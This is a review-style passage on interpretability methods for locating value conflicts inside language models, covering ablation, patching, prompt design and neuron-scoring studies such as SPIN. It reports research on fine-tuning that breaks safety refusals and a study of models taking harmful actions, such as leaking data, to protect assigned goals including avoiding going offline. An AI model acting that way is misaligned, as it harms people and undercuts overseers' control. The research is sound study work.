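# Finding where competing values collide inside a language model

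## What it means for two values to collide inside a network

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Developers first train the network on a very large body of text, then on sample answers and ratings of answers to make it helpful, honest, harmless, fair and careful with private data. These aims are mostly compatible, but sometimes serving one means doing worse on another, which is called a value conflict. Mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain a network's behaviour from its internal computations, has tools for finding the parts of the network involved in both aims. Researchers can then ask whether those parts are safe to edit.

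For work on a network's internals, it is useful to define a value as a consistent push towards one kind of answer. Privacy, in this sense, is whatever makes a model withhold personal details across many differently worded requests for them. This definition does not imply that a model holds values as people do. It is narrower than the one in *Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus and colleagues, 2025), which counted as a value any normative consideration that seemed to shape an answer to a subjective question. *Values in the Wild* examined 308,210 conversations with the Claude models of the AI company Anthropic and catalogued 3,307 values, including "helpfulness", which appeared in 23.4% of the conversations, and "transparency", in 17.4%. The study identified these values from the answers alone and made no claim about what the model is like inside.

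### The parts of the network

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which process text through a stack of layers. At each token the network keeps a long list of numbers, a vector, that every layer reads from and adds to. This running vector is the residual stream. Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*, write the update at layer *l* as

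h(l) = h(l−1) + a(l) + f(l),

where *a* is the output of the layer's attention part and *f* that of its feed-forward part, often called the MLP. After the last layer a final matrix turns the stream into one score per vocabulary token, the token's logit, and a standard formula turns the logits into probabilities. Since the layers only ever add, a researcher can split a final logit, at least approximately, into what each component contributed to it.

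An attention head copies information from earlier tokens into the stream at the current token. A neuron is one unit of a feed-forward layer. It becomes active when the stream matches a certain pattern, and it then adds a fixed vector scaled by its activity. Not all papers use "neuron" this way. *The Tug of War Within* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2024) uses it for a single weight, which is only one entry in a matrix.

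Heads and neurons are built into the architecture, while other units of analysis are patterns that researchers find in the activity. A direction is a vector in the residual stream that researchers interpret as the presence of a concept or a leaning. The inner product of the stream with that vector measures how strongly the concept is present. Networks appear to store more concepts than the stream has dimensions by letting their directions overlap slightly, which is called superposition. As a result, a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are designed to undo this overlap. An SAE is a small separate network that learns a large dictionary of vectors, called SAE features, and approximates a layer's activations as the sum of a few of them at a time. Training penalises both the error of the approximation and the total activity of the features, and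 the second penalty keeps the number of active features low. *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of the field by Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), reports that the dictionary is typically 16 to 128 times as large as the model's width.

A circuit is a set of components together with the connections through which they produce a behaviour. Rai and colleagues give a small, well-known example, in which a model has seen "Mr Dursley" earlier in a text and must continue a later "Mr D" with "urs". One head records at each token which token came before it. A later head uses that record to find the token that followed the earlier "D" and raises its logit. Neither head produces this behaviour alone, and listing the two heads without their connection would not explain it.

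### Ablation, patching and steering

An attention head that is active whenever a prompt mentions an illness may have no influence on the answer. To test whether it does, researchers change the head and watch the output. In the general method Zhang and colleagues describe, researchers choose a number that summarises the output, such as the logit of one token, then replace a component's activity with something else and record how much the number changes.

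Ablation replaces a component's output with zero or with its average over many prompts. If the behaviour disappears, it depended on that component. Zero is the cruder choice because the component may never output zero in normal operation, in which case later layers receive a residual stream unlike any in training.

Activation patching copies the component's activity from a different run. In a classic experiment, which the same survey describes, Meng and colleagues looked for where a model stores the fact that the Space Needle is in Seattle. They added noise to the tokens of "Space Needle", which sharply lowered the probability of "Seattle", and then restored the original internal states one by one. The answer came back when they restored states in early feed-forward layers at the name or in late attention layers at the last token of the prompt. To study a value conflict, one could run the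 model on two prompts, one in which a colleague has agreed to share her diagnosis and one in which she has not, then copy one head's activity from the first run into the second and see whether the answer changes.

Steering changes a model's activations while it runs, without changing its weights, by adding a direction, removing it, or fixing its strength. The usual method is to average the activations on prompts that bring out a behaviour, subtract the average on prompts that bring out its opposite, and add a multiple of the difference to the residual stream.

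Each of these interventions can also change behaviour that nobody meant to change. Any such change is a side effect.

### Trade-off and interference

Suppose an assistant answers the telephone for an office, and a caller asks why a colleague is away. The assistant has her diagnosis on file. Honesty and helpfulness favour telling the caller, but doing so would violate her privacy. The assistant could say "She is on leave", which is true and discreet but leaves out most of what the caller wanted to know. This conflict is a trade-off that lies in the task itself, so any model or human receptionist would face it, and no available answer would fully serve both sides.

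Fairness and privacy are seldom opposed in this way. A model can usually refuse to reveal somebody's social security number and still treat social groups equally. But Qian and colleagues found that fine-tuning (a further, smaller round of training) for privacy awareness lowered models' fairness awareness, which they attribute partly to "neurons" that serve both. This is interference, where one answer could serve both values, but training or editing the model for one damages the other because they share parts.

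The distinction matters because better training or a well-placed edit might remove interference, whereas a trade-off leaves only the choice of how much weight to give each value. Some training methods make that choice explicit. *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (2026) describes one in which the user sets the weights and training moves towards points where no small change would improve all the objectives at once. Someone who mistakes the diagnosis case for interference may find an edit that seems to resolve the conflict but only makes the model tell more or fewer callers about the diagnosis.

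Telling the two apart from data is harder than defining them. In *Which Objectives Need a Dial?*, Tsoi and Dönmez (2026) counted how often two objectives favoured different answers from the same pair. In one set of human ratings, helpfulness and correctness disagreed on 2.7% of pairs, and training on both improved both at every weighting tried. Helpfulness and concision disagreed on 77.4%, and in the main runs no weighting improved both. On a second dataset, rated by GPT-4, helpfulness and truthfulness looked compatible by this measure, yet every trained model scored lower on truthfulness than it had before training. Much of that drop was an artefact. The trained models had become long-winded and repetitive, and suppressing the repetition raised scores on both objectives by 0.10 to 0.15. An apparent conflict can therefore also come from how the answers are scored. A high rate of disagreement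 does not prove a trade-off either, since it covers only the two answers in each pair, and a third might have scored well on both objectives.

Young (2026), in *What Is the Alignment Tax?*, offers the closest thing to a formal version of the distinction. The theory assumes that safety and each capability correspond to directions in the network's activations. The "tax rate" τ is the squared length of the part of the safety direction that lies within the space the capability directions span: 0 if safety is at right angles to all of them, 1 if it lies wholly inside. Young splits it in two:

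τ = τ₀ + R(d).

The first term comes from overlap that would remain in an infinitely wide network, because the data or the tasks tie the concepts together. The second comes from packing many directions into *d* dimensions. If *m* unrelated capabilities point in random directions, the second term is about *m*/*d*, so 40 of them in a stream of 4,096 dimensions would contribute roughly 0.01. Doubling the width would halve that. Young proposes separating the two terms by plotting the performance lost to alignment on each task against model width. The loss is incidental if it shrinks as width grows and intrinsic if it levels off. The same geometry applies to two safety objectives, such as harmlessness and helpfulness.

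The match with trade-off and interference is imperfect. Squaring removes the sign, so a high τ means that safety and capability move together, either in the same direction or in opposite ones. Intrinsic overlap can also come from topics that occur together in the training text, even if no request forces a choice between them. If the number of capabilities grows as fast as the width, the packing term does not shrink. Still, the plot is one of the few proposed ways to distinguish the two kinds of conflict by measurement.

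### Conflict during training and conflict during an answer

Two objectives can also collide during training. Each objective has a loss, a number that training is meant to lower, and a gradient, which points in the direction in weight space that raises the loss fastest. If the two gradients are g₁ and g₂, a small step of size η against g₁ changes the second loss by about −η⟨g₁, g₂⟩. When the inner product ⟨g₁, g₂⟩ is negative, the step that improves the first objective therefore makes the second worse. *NeuronGuard* (2026) reports negative inner products between the gradients for a user's fine-tuning task and for safety in a large fraction of training steps. One remedy is to remove the part of the step that causes the conflict. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) does this by projecting each safety gradient so that it is at right angles to directions associated with general capabilities.

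Opposed gradients explain only part of the damage. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) fine-tuned safety-trained models on only a hundred harmless examples and measured how often harmful requests succeeded. They succeeded less often when the examples were chosen for the least gradient conflict than when they were chosen at random, but the success rate still exceeded 52% in every condition. Ordinary weight drift was enough to break refusals. If training for one value damages another, researchers therefore cannot assume that the two objectives were pushing the same weights in opposite directions.

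When two values conflict during a single answer, the model's weights are fixed, and two influences push the next token in different directions. The closest well-studied case is conflict between facts. *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) examined four models that had stored contradictory information and located the conflict in a subset of attention heads in the last few layers. It tentatively concludes that separate circuits each retrieve their own fact and the strongest signal determines the output, with no general mechanism for resolving the conflict. It is still unknown whether conflicts between values work the same way.

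Either kind of conflict can occur without the other. Training for privacy could weaken a model's responses to all unfair requests without privacy and fairness competing over a token in any prompt. The telephone call sets two influences against each other in any model that has learned both, even if they did not conflict during training. Gradients are the natural evidence for conflict during training, and ablation and patching for conflict over a token.

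### Signs of a conflict site

A component, direction or connection is a conflict site if the influences of two values meet there and changing it changes which value prevails. The patterns that researchers look for tend to be better evidence for one of these conditions than for the other.

Sometimes the same part of the network serves both values. This overlap is easy to detect, but its importance is easy to overrate, since a head that merely recognises medical vocabulary would be useful to both privacy and helpfulness. In other cases, separate parts push the answer in opposite directions. This also happens in tasks with no moral content. Zhang and colleagues recount that when a model completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", some heads raise the logit of "Mary" while others attend to the same name and lower it. Opposition therefore shows that influences meet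 at the output, but not that they are values. In the third pattern, a shared path splits into one branch for each value. *Where Paths Split* (Yuan, Zhang and Kasneci, 2026) defines branch points as layers where two ethical frameworks share attention heads but diverge in their feed-forward units.

An invented example, numbers included, shows how these patterns can occur separately. In the telephone call, the next token begins either to disclose the diagnosis or to withhold it. The logit difference is the logit of disclosing minus that of withholding, so a positive value favours disclosure. Head A adds +1.8 to it and head B adds −2.3. An earlier head, C, picks out the colleague's name and the diagnosis and passes them on to both. C adds nothing to the difference directly, but A and B each lose half their effect without it. Apart from these effects, nothing in the network contributes to the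 difference or reacts when a head is removed.

| Run | Head A | Head B | Logit difference | Chance of disclosing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | +1.8 | −2.3 | −0.5 | 38% |
| Without A | 0 | −2.3 | −2.3 | 9% |
| Without B | +1.8 | 0 | +1.8 | 86% |
| Without C | +0.9 | −1.15 | −0.25 | 44% |

The probabilities are calculated over the two tokens only. The intact model leans towards withholding, and ablating B reverses the answer. Doubling A's output also reverses it, giving +1.3, although ablating A only makes the model lean further towards withholding. A researcher who looked only for ablations that reverse the answer could therefore dismiss A. The result also depends on the type of ablation. If B contributes −0.9 on an average prompt, replacing its output with that average gives +0.9 and a 71% chance of disclosing, compared with 86% when its output is set to zero.

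Head C is the only one of the three parts that both values use, but it does not determine which one wins. Removing it shrinks both pushes by the same proportion, and doubling its influence enlarges both by the same proportion (to a difference of −0.75), so the sign of the difference stays the same. If C had fed B more strongly than A, removing it could have flipped the answer. We therefore have to intervene on a shared head to find out whether it affects which value wins.

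A similar gap between locating a part and finding its direct effect appears in real models. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (2026) located attention heads involved in moral evaluation in 14 models and compared them with the ten heads with the largest direct effect on the answer. The two groups shared a median of one head with one prompt format and none with another. The located heads affected the answer through later components, and replacing their output with its average disrupted judgments about other kinds of norms at least as much as moral judgments.

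## Writing prompts that set two values against each other

Methods for locating a conflict site compare a network's activity across prompts, so they can only detect what differs between those prompts. In many studies, researchers take one dataset for each value, list the parts of the network that matter most on each, and look for parts that appear on both lists, without ever showing the model a conflict.

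In *Towards Multi-Value Alignment via Value Localization in LLMs*, Ma, Jiang and colleagues (2026) used a separate dataset for each value: TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, for honesty; about 52,000 conversations in which raters had compared two replies, for harmlessness; and a set of rated answers, for helpfulness. Qian and colleagues built their fairness and privacy sets by searching one collection of conversations for sensitive phrases, then found the weights that were important for both values.

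Separate datasets for each value work well for studying interference, which can occur without any prompt that involves both values, but they work badly for studying trade-offs. In the telephone example, an honesty dataset might identify heads A and C, and a privacy dataset heads B and C. Keeping only the heads that both datasets identify would leave C, the only one that did not affect which value won, and discard A and B, which pushed the answer in opposite directions. To find heads like A and B, researchers need prompts that involve both values.

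### Pairs from a theory of values

One way to choose the pairs is to take them from psychology. Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic human values arranges ten values in a circle, with compatible values next to each other and opposed ones on opposite sides. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts*, took 12 conflicts from this circle. Four pair power or achievement with universalism or benevolence. The other eight pair self-direction, stimulation or hedonism with security, conformity or tradition. The researchers left out hedonism against security because hedonism conflicts mainly with conformity and tradition.

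For each pair of values, the researchers wrote a public, a professional and a personal scenario. In one, an athlete about to break a world record sees a rival collapse, and stopping to help means losing the record. The researchers used OpenAI's GPT-4o to turn the 36 templates into 1,440 questions, which they put to ten models.

The models' priorities depended heavily on how the researchers asked. Compared with a standard questionnaire about abstract values, the concrete conflicts raised the relative priority of tradition and benevolence in all ten models and lowered that of conformity in nine. Assigning the model a stakeholder's role moved its answers towards that stakeholder's value. In 93 of 100 combinations of model and value, the value's score was highest when the role favoured it, lower with no role and lowest when the role opposed it. When the prompt demanded an immediate, binding choice,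 all ten models gave security higher priority and hedonism lower priority. When the prompt invited criticism of the values, every model still gave self-direction and universalism a neutral or favourable evaluation on average, but evaluations of power, achievement and four other values turned negative.

The design has drawbacks for studying the network's internals. Privacy is not one of Schwartz's ten values, and the questionnaire counts honesty as part of benevolence, so the circle does not include a conflict between privacy and honesty. Its oppositions also come from research on people and may not hold in a network. The version that requires a binding choice opens with an urgent message from a commander, so a difference in activity between it and the neutral version could come from any of the new words. Even the five questions built from one template share few words, which guards against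 memorised answers but makes activation patching difficult, since patching works best when two prompts match token by token.

### One request under opposite priorities

Che and Wu (2026), in *Constitutional Value Potentials*, kept the request fixed and changed only the rule for resolving the conflict. They wrote 379 requests covering 16 pairs of values, all ordinary messages that name neither value. In one, a user wants a glowing five-star review of a cousin's café they have not yet visited, which sets helpfulness against honesty. In another, a user wants to knock down a wasp nest without professional help. A clause in the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) puts one value first, and a reversed version puts the other first. For the wasp nest, the model is instructed either to protect against harm even if the answer is less complete, or to give the fully useful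 answer even at some risk.

Because the request stays the same, a difference between the two runs cannot come from its topic, but it can come from the clause. For three pairs, including harmlessness against privacy, a predictor given only the prompt's clause scored above 0.875 in several models, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Activity that seems to track the outcome of such a conflict may therefore only track the clause. For this reason, Che and Wu, who used the prompts to look for a direction that different conflicts share, also measured prediction among responses to prompts with the same clause.

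Reversing the priority clause also tests whether the model follows an instruction, which is not the same as testing which value it favors on its own. For some pairs, Che and Wu therefore also ran the requests without a priority clause.

### Preference data already split by objective

A cheaper option is to reuse the human ratings that developers collect for training. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) introduced the best-known set, HH-RLHF. For the helpful half, crowdworkers asked a model for help with text tasks and chose the better of two replies. For the harmless half, they tried to provoke harmful replies and marked the more harmful of the two. Models trained to predict the ratings in one half did much worse than chance on the other. If what they learned from one half were irrelevant to the other,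 they would have scored near chance, so it must have led them to wrong predictions.

Tanwar and Atanasova (2026), in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, used this split to train reward models, networks that score answers, on the helpful half, the harmless half or both. Of the test items that at least one of the two specialised models got right, the models trained on both halves got 57% right on helpfulness tasks and 62% on harmlessness tasks. These figures probably exaggerate the loss from training on both halves. When the two specialised models disagree about which of two answers is better, one of them must be right, so the count includes many items that one model got right by chance.

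The helpfulness and harmlessness halves of HH-RLHF also differ in the kinds of requests they contain. A neuron that responds to hostile questions would therefore look like a harmlessness neuron, and few prompts in either half may contain a real conflict. *Safe RLHF* (2023) avoids these problems by having annotators rank the same two responses twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. If the question is how to become a serial killer, the fuller answer ranks higher for helpfulness and lower for harmlessness. Researchers can select the pairs on which the two rankings disagree to find single prompts where the values conflict.

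### A goal against a harm

Some prompts set a goal against a harm instead of a second value. Jaipersaud and Creager (2026), in *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*, gave a model a goal that it could keep only by doing harm. They crossed 14 goals, from avoiding ten minutes offline to preventing a hundred deaths, with 18 harms, from leaking a meeting schedule to cancelling an emergency dispatch. The harm is a means and has no value of its own, so a clause that put "harm first" would make little sense.

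The writer of such a conflict can adjust the stakes on each side separately. In tests on Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, the importance of the goal and the severity of the harm were measured in separate comparisons and added together, and the sum explained 56% of the variation in the model's choices on conflicts left out of the fit. If one side always wins, the writer can therefore raise the stakes on the other.

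### Scoring the answers

Open answers need a score before anyone can relate them to activity in the network. Che and Wu had another language model, Kimi K2.6, rate from 0 to 100 how far each response preserved each value. For values *i* and *j*, the outcome is the difference

y = s(i) − s(j),

which runs from −100 to +100 and is positive when the response favours *i*. The judge's instructions were to score what the response provides, whatever its caveats. With no clause and no intervention, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model averaged +2.9 for harmlessness against helpfulness and −71.5 for privacy against autonomy. A pair as lopsided as the latter offers few answers in which privacy wins, so there is little to compare.

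The difference between the two scores also doesn't show how high they are. Scores of 90 and 85 give the same difference as 10 and 5, although the first response serves both values and the second serves neither. Keeping both scores is useful because a prompt that often draws high scores on both values does not contain a trade-off.

Many responses don't clearly favor either value. Che and Wu treated a margin smaller than 15 in either direction as undecided. On ten pairs of values, most involving helpfulness or autonomy, 81.2% of the Qwen2.5 models' responses were decisive, compared with 45.6% on six pairs of protective values, such as honesty against privacy. If researchers drop the undecided responses, they may find a site that matters in clear cases but not in close ones.

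Some responses do not resolve the conflict at all. Jaipersaud and Creager kept these as a separate category and split the rate of harmful action into two factors:

P(harmful) = P(resolved) × P(harmful, given resolved).

When the model had to discover the conflict by reading a simulated mailbox, it took the harmful action in 2.8% of runs. This low rate is weak evidence of restraint, because 84% of runs ended with neither the harmful action nor a refusal. In the remaining runs, the model took the harmful action about one time in six. The labels are uncertain, since an author who checked 30 runs agreed with the judge on 25.

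Model judges are hard to validate. When Che and Wu gave Kimi K2.6 a second rubric for 1,000 responses, 98.6% of the labels stayed the same, but that shows only that the judge is consistent. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues compared how GPT-4o and three human annotators rated the strength with which 150 responses expressed a value. The average correlation was 0.75 between GPT-4o and the humans, and 0.76 between the humans. Agreement with a second model judge is weaker evidence than it seems. In *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026) studied ratings of answers in Indian languages. On two subjective criteria, model judges agreed with one another about as much as people did, but their agreement with people was only 58% and 66% of that level. On a criterion with checkable requirements, it was 88%. How well an answer protects privacy is probably closer to the subjective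 criteria.

Human labels are also an imperfect standard. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) found that, across three benchmarks, raters lacked full consensus on more than a third of the items for every criterion. It therefore makes sense to keep the individual ratings and check whether the disputed responses also have small margins.

### Multiple choice and open answers

With a multiple-choice prompt, the logit difference between the two answer labels serves as the score, so no judge is needed. Swapping the labels in half the prompts cancels any bias toward the letter A.

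The format can change the result, however. Jaipersaud and Creager gave the model the same 94 conflicts in the same fictional scenarios. The probability of the harmful option was 37.5% when the model chose between two labels. The model took the harmful option in 47.8% of responses when it described its next action in a sentence, and in 73.8% when it had to issue a command to a software tool. A component that determines which label the model chooses may therefore have less influence on what the model does in other settings.

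Forced choices can also make a model appear to prefer one value when it has little preference. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) let 24 models answer "Equal Preference" or "Depends" when comparing two values in the abstract. Between 48% and 100% of answers were neutral, depending on the model. *GYROval* (2026) reviews studies with conflicting findings on whether forced choice exaggerates or weakens the values that models express. A sensible compromise is to use the single-token format to search for a site and open answers to check that the site matters.

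### A prompt set for privacy and honesty

Setting honesty against privacy is harder than it looks. In the telephone call, the discreet answer was also true; it was only less helpful. Privacy conflicts with honesty only when a refusal would itself reveal private information. In the invented set below, it would, because the caller already knows the answer for someone else.

| Part | Wording |
|---|---|
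| Note on file, with conflict | Dana is away for chemotherapy. She has decided that colleagues cannot know. |
| Note on file, without conflict | Dana is away for chemotherapy. She has decided that colleagues can know. |
| Request from a colleague | Yesterday you told me Tom's absence had nothing to do with his health. Is it the same with Dana? |
| Honesty clause | If a true answer would expose someone's personal affairs, put the truth first. |
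| Privacy clause | If a true answer would expose someone's personal affairs, put the person first. |

The six prompts share the same request and combine each of the two notes with the honesty clause, the privacy clause or no clause. The prompts without a clause show the model's default leaning. To test whether a head responds to the conflict, a researcher can measure how much its activity changes between the two clauses with the note that creates a conflict, then subtract the change measured with the note that does not. A head that reacts only to the word "truth" should change equally in both cases, so its effect cancels out. Comparing the two notes directly is riskier because a head may react to the word "cannot" rather than to the conflict. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* examines this confound.

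A quick measure of how strongly the model favours honesty is the logit of "No" minus that of "Yes" for the first word of the answer, since "No" is true and "Yes" is a lie that protects Dana. Half the prompts instead ask "Is it different with Dana?", which swaps the roles of the two words so that any general bias towards "Yes" cancels out.

Open-ended answers are harder to score. Suppose the assistant replies that it cannot discuss Dana's health. A judge who notices that this refusal itself reveals something about her health might give 85 for honesty and 40 for privacy, a margin of +45. A judge who misses this might give the same honesty score but 90 for privacy, making the margin −5, which counts as undecided. Replies like this are the most worth showing to human raters.

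Each pair of values needs more than one request, because an attention head might respond to a request's topic, such as chemotherapy or office gossip, rather than to the conflict between the values. Che and Wu wrote between 20 and 50 requests for each of their first ten pairs. They put all responses to a given request in either the training set or the test set, so that a classifier could not do well merely by recognising requests from the training set.

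## Locating the conflict in neurons

Most searches for a conflict in neurons follow the same four steps:

1. Score every neuron for how much it matters to value A, then for how much it matters to value B.
2. Keep the highest-scoring neurons for each value, for example the top 10%.
3. Find the neurons that appear on both lists.
4. Ablate these shared neurons and measure how behaviour changes on both values.

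The procedure takes little compute, but its third step is weak because two long lists always share some neurons, and a neuron can be on both for reasons unrelated to either value. How often that happens depends largely on the score.

### Three ways to score a neuron

The simplest score is a neuron's average activity. For neuron *j* and a set of texts *D* that involve one value,

s(j) = average of a(j, x) over the texts x in D,

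where a(j, x) is the neuron's activity on text *x*. This score lacks a point of comparison. A neuron that is very active on text about privacy may be just as active on recipes.

Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding How Value Neurons Shape the Generation of Specified Values in LLMs*, built a comparison into the score. Their method, ValueLocate, uses four broad groups of values from Schwartz's theory, such as conservation and openness to change. The model reads a description of someone who holds a value, or of someone who holds its opposite, and then answers a question about an everyday situation from that point of view. For each prompt, the researchers add up a neuron's activity over all the tokens and note whether the total is positive. The score is

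δ(j) = p⁺(j) − p⁻(j),

where p⁺ is the share of prompts with a positive total when the description fits the value, and p⁻ is the share when it fits the opposite. A neuron that is active on everything has both shares near 1, so its score is near 0. Neurons with δ of at least 0.03 count as supporting the value, and those at −0.03 or below as opposing it. In Llama-3.1-8B, fewer than 0.4% of neurons met either threshold, and most of these were in the middle layers.

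To test the neurons, Su and colleagues amplified the supporting ones and removed any positive activity from the opposing ones. A language model then rated how strongly the answers expressed the value. Across four models and four groups of values, editing the neurons ValueLocate chose produced higher ratings than editing those chosen by three existing methods in 14 of 16 cases. Editing randomly chosen neurons made little difference.

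The sign of δ is useful for studying conflicts because a neuron with a positive score for privacy and a negative one for honesty is a better candidate for a conflict site than one with positive scores for both. But δ may also reflect the wording of the descriptions, because the total includes the neuron's activity while the model reads them. It also misses neurons that are always active but more strongly for one value.

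The third score applies to a single weight, which Qian and colleagues call a "neuron". For the weight W in row *i* and column *j* of a matrix,

I(i, j) = average of |W(i, j) · ∂L/∂W(i, j)|,

where the loss L is the negative log-probability of a sample answer given its question. Setting a weight *w* to zero changes the loss by roughly −w · ∂L/∂w, so the score estimates how much the loss would change without that weight. Taking the absolute value discards the direction of the change. A weight that makes the sample answer more likely can therefore score as high as one that makes it less likely.

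### Zeroing weights shared by fairness and privacy

Qian and colleagues used the weight-times-gradient score in SPIN, one of the first attempts to find and remove what two values share inside a language model. The models they used, including Qwen2-7B and Llama 2, are now old, but later studies follow much the same procedure.

The researchers first fine-tuned models on 1,000 questions and answers about privacy. A judge model then measured each model's "awareness" of privacy and fairness, which is the share of test questions it handled appropriately. In Qwen2-7B, privacy awareness rose from 0.741 to 0.827, while fairness awareness fell from 0.668 to 0.365. Fairness awareness also fell in Mistral-7B, from 0.623 to 0.529, and in Vicuna-7B, from 0.550 to 0.451.

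SPIN involves no training. Qian and colleagues scored the weights in the feed-forward layers on 1,000 fairness examples and 1,000 privacy examples. For each set, they listed the highest-scoring weights in each matrix. For most models this was the top 0.00005%, or about 30 of the 58.7 million weights in a Mistral-7B matrix. They then set to zero the weights that appeared on both lists, except those also on a third list built from 128 general instructions.

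The table compares SPIN with full fine-tuning on equal amounts of fairness and privacy data. Each cell gives fairness awareness first, then privacy awareness.

| Model | Original | Fine-tuned on both | SPIN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 0.668 / 0.741 | 0.542 / 0.790 | 0.750 / 0.845 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.623 / 0.664 | 0.557 / 0.779 | 0.634 / 0.715 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.550 / 0.376 | 0.405 / 0.530 | 0.578 / 0.441 |
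| Llama 2 7B | 0.739 / 0.750 | 0.548 / 0.676 | 0.775 / 0.843 |

SPIN improved both fairness and privacy in all four models and barely changed their scores on general benchmarks. Zeroing randomly chosen weights did not help. Since both values can improve together, the loss of fairness after privacy training was not inevitable.

It is less clear that shared weights caused the loss. Fairness fell in every model even when half the fine-tuning examples showed fair answers, and privacy also fell in Llama 2. Fine-tuning Qwen2-7B for privacy lowered its score on handling toxic content from 0.672 to 0.450. A simpler explanation is that fine-tuning weakened refusals in general, as *When Safety Routing Breaks* found after fine-tuning on harmless examples.

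SPIN's gains could also come from more frequent refusals, which would raise both scores even if the edit had not separated fairness from privacy. After the edit, Qwen2-7B used phrases such as "I'm sorry" and "I cannot" more often. In one example, a user asks which ethnic group is "backward", and the edited model declines to discuss politics. Qian and colleagues acknowledge that a model can refuse such questions without recognising what is wrong with them, and that distinguishing refusal from recognition is an open problem. Harmless questions that mention race or personal information would help test whether the edit simply made the model refuse more.

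The choice of weights raises a similar doubt. SPIN removes the weights with the most influence on fair and private answers, yet the answers improve. Those weights may have been making good answers less likely, but the score does not measure the direction of their influence. SPIN also worked when Qian and colleagues chose the weights using unfair and privacy-violating answers, so the weights may matter for answering any question on these topics, whatever values the answers reflect. SPIN excludes weights that matter for general ability, but this is only a partial safeguard because each list is so short that a weight ranked 31st on general instructions could still be removed.

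### The mutual-information argument

Qian and colleagues justify SPIN with mutual information, I(X; Y), which measures how much one variable reveals about another. Suppose the network represents a fairness question as (X, Z₁) and a privacy question as (Y, Z₂), where Z₁ and Z₂ are the parts that shared weights produce. Then

I[(X, Z₁); (Y, Z₂)] = I(X; Y) + I(Z₁; Y | X) + I(Z₂; X | Y) + I(Z₁; Z₂ | X, Y).

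None of these terms can be negative. Removing Z₁ and Z₂ leaves only the first term, so mutual information falls if the last term was above zero. Qian and colleagues estimated mutual information in the final layer and found that SPIN lowered it in all four models.

The identity is correct, but it does not explain why the answers should improve. Setting every activation to zero would also remove all mutual information, but it would leave the model useless. The measurement is also a problem, because mutual information requires paired observations, and questions about stereotypes do not pair naturally with questions about home addresses. If the researchers draw the two questions independently, the true mutual information is zero before and after the edit. The measured fall might then reflect only a change in the size or spread of the activations.

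### Reward models trained to be helpful, harmless or both

Tanwar and Atanasova looked for conflict in the neurons of 54 small reward models, the largest with 1.7 billion parameters. They had trained these models from three sizes each of GPT-2 and SmolLM2, with three runs per size for helpfulness, three for harmlessness and three for both.

The models trained on both kept only about 60% of what the specialised models got right, a measure Tanwar and Atanasova call behavioural retention. Low retention need not mean that training on both did damage, as the XSTest benchmark shows. It mixes harmful prompts with prompts that only sound harmful.

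| Model trained for | Correctly prefers a refusal | Correctly prefers an answer | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 99% | 6% | 52% |
| Helpfulness | 12% | 91% | 51% |
| Both | 86% | 64% | 75% |

The harmlessness models nearly always prefer refusals, and the helpfulness models nearly always prefer answers, so one group or the other gets almost every item right. Retention therefore counts almost every mistake by the models trained on both as a lost ability, even though these models are much better than either specialised group at telling the two kinds of prompt apart.

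Tanwar and Atanasova looked for the neurons behind each objective by selecting the 10% with the highest mean activation in each model and setting their output to zero. On average, the harmlessness models lost 12 points of accuracy on harmlessness tasks, and the helpfulness models lost 7 on helpfulness tasks. The effect varied widely. The harmlessness version of GPT-2 Large lost nothing, while that of the largest SmolLM2 lost 24 points. Accuracy on the opposite kind of task rose slightly in the harmlessness models and by about 5 points in the helpfulness models. Tanwar and Atanasova conclude that the neurons promote one objective and often suppress the other.

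The ablation may have produced these gains just by making the models' scores noisier. On XSTest, it lowered the harmlessness models' accuracy from 99% to 71% on prompts that deserved a refusal and raised it from 6% to 33% on prompts that deserved an answer. Both figures moved towards 50%, the accuracy expected from guessing, and noisier scores would cause that even if the neurons had no particular link to harmlessness.

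The type of ablation adds to the doubt. Setting a neuron to zero disturbs the network most when the neuron is normally very active, and these neurons were chosen for high average activity. In the harmlessness version of GPT-2 Medium, accuracy on the original preference data was about 72% before ablation and 52% after zeroing, but 73% when the neurons' output was replaced with its average. Other models did far worse with averages, and one fell to 22%. Tanwar and Atanasova preferred zeroing because its results were more stable, but that does not make it a better test of what the neurons contribute.

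The lists from the helpfulness and harmlessness models shared about half their neurons. In the models trained on both objectives, zeroing the shared neurons lowered scores by 10 points on harmlessness tasks and 4.4 points on helpfulness tasks. Zeroing the neurons unique to either list lowered scores by at most 1.2 points.

Activation patching provided the most direct evidence of conflict. Tanwar and Atanasova copied the shared neurons' activity from each specialised model into the model trained on both. For each task, they recorded +1 if the two patches changed accuracy in the same direction, −1 if they changed it in opposite directions, and 0 if neither had an effect. The average on harmlessness tasks was −0.50 for shared neurons, compared with +0.38 for randomly chosen ones. On helpfulness tasks, the averages were −0.04 and +0.09 respectively.

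The shared neurons therefore carry information that can push judgments about harmful requests in opposite directions. This does not prove that the two objectives compete for limited space. The specialised models already gave opposite judgments on many of these requests, so copying activity from any neurons that help carry the judgment could produce the same result. A reward model has only one output, which both objectives must affect, so neurons close to that output could serve both without either objective harming the other.

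### How much overlap to expect by chance

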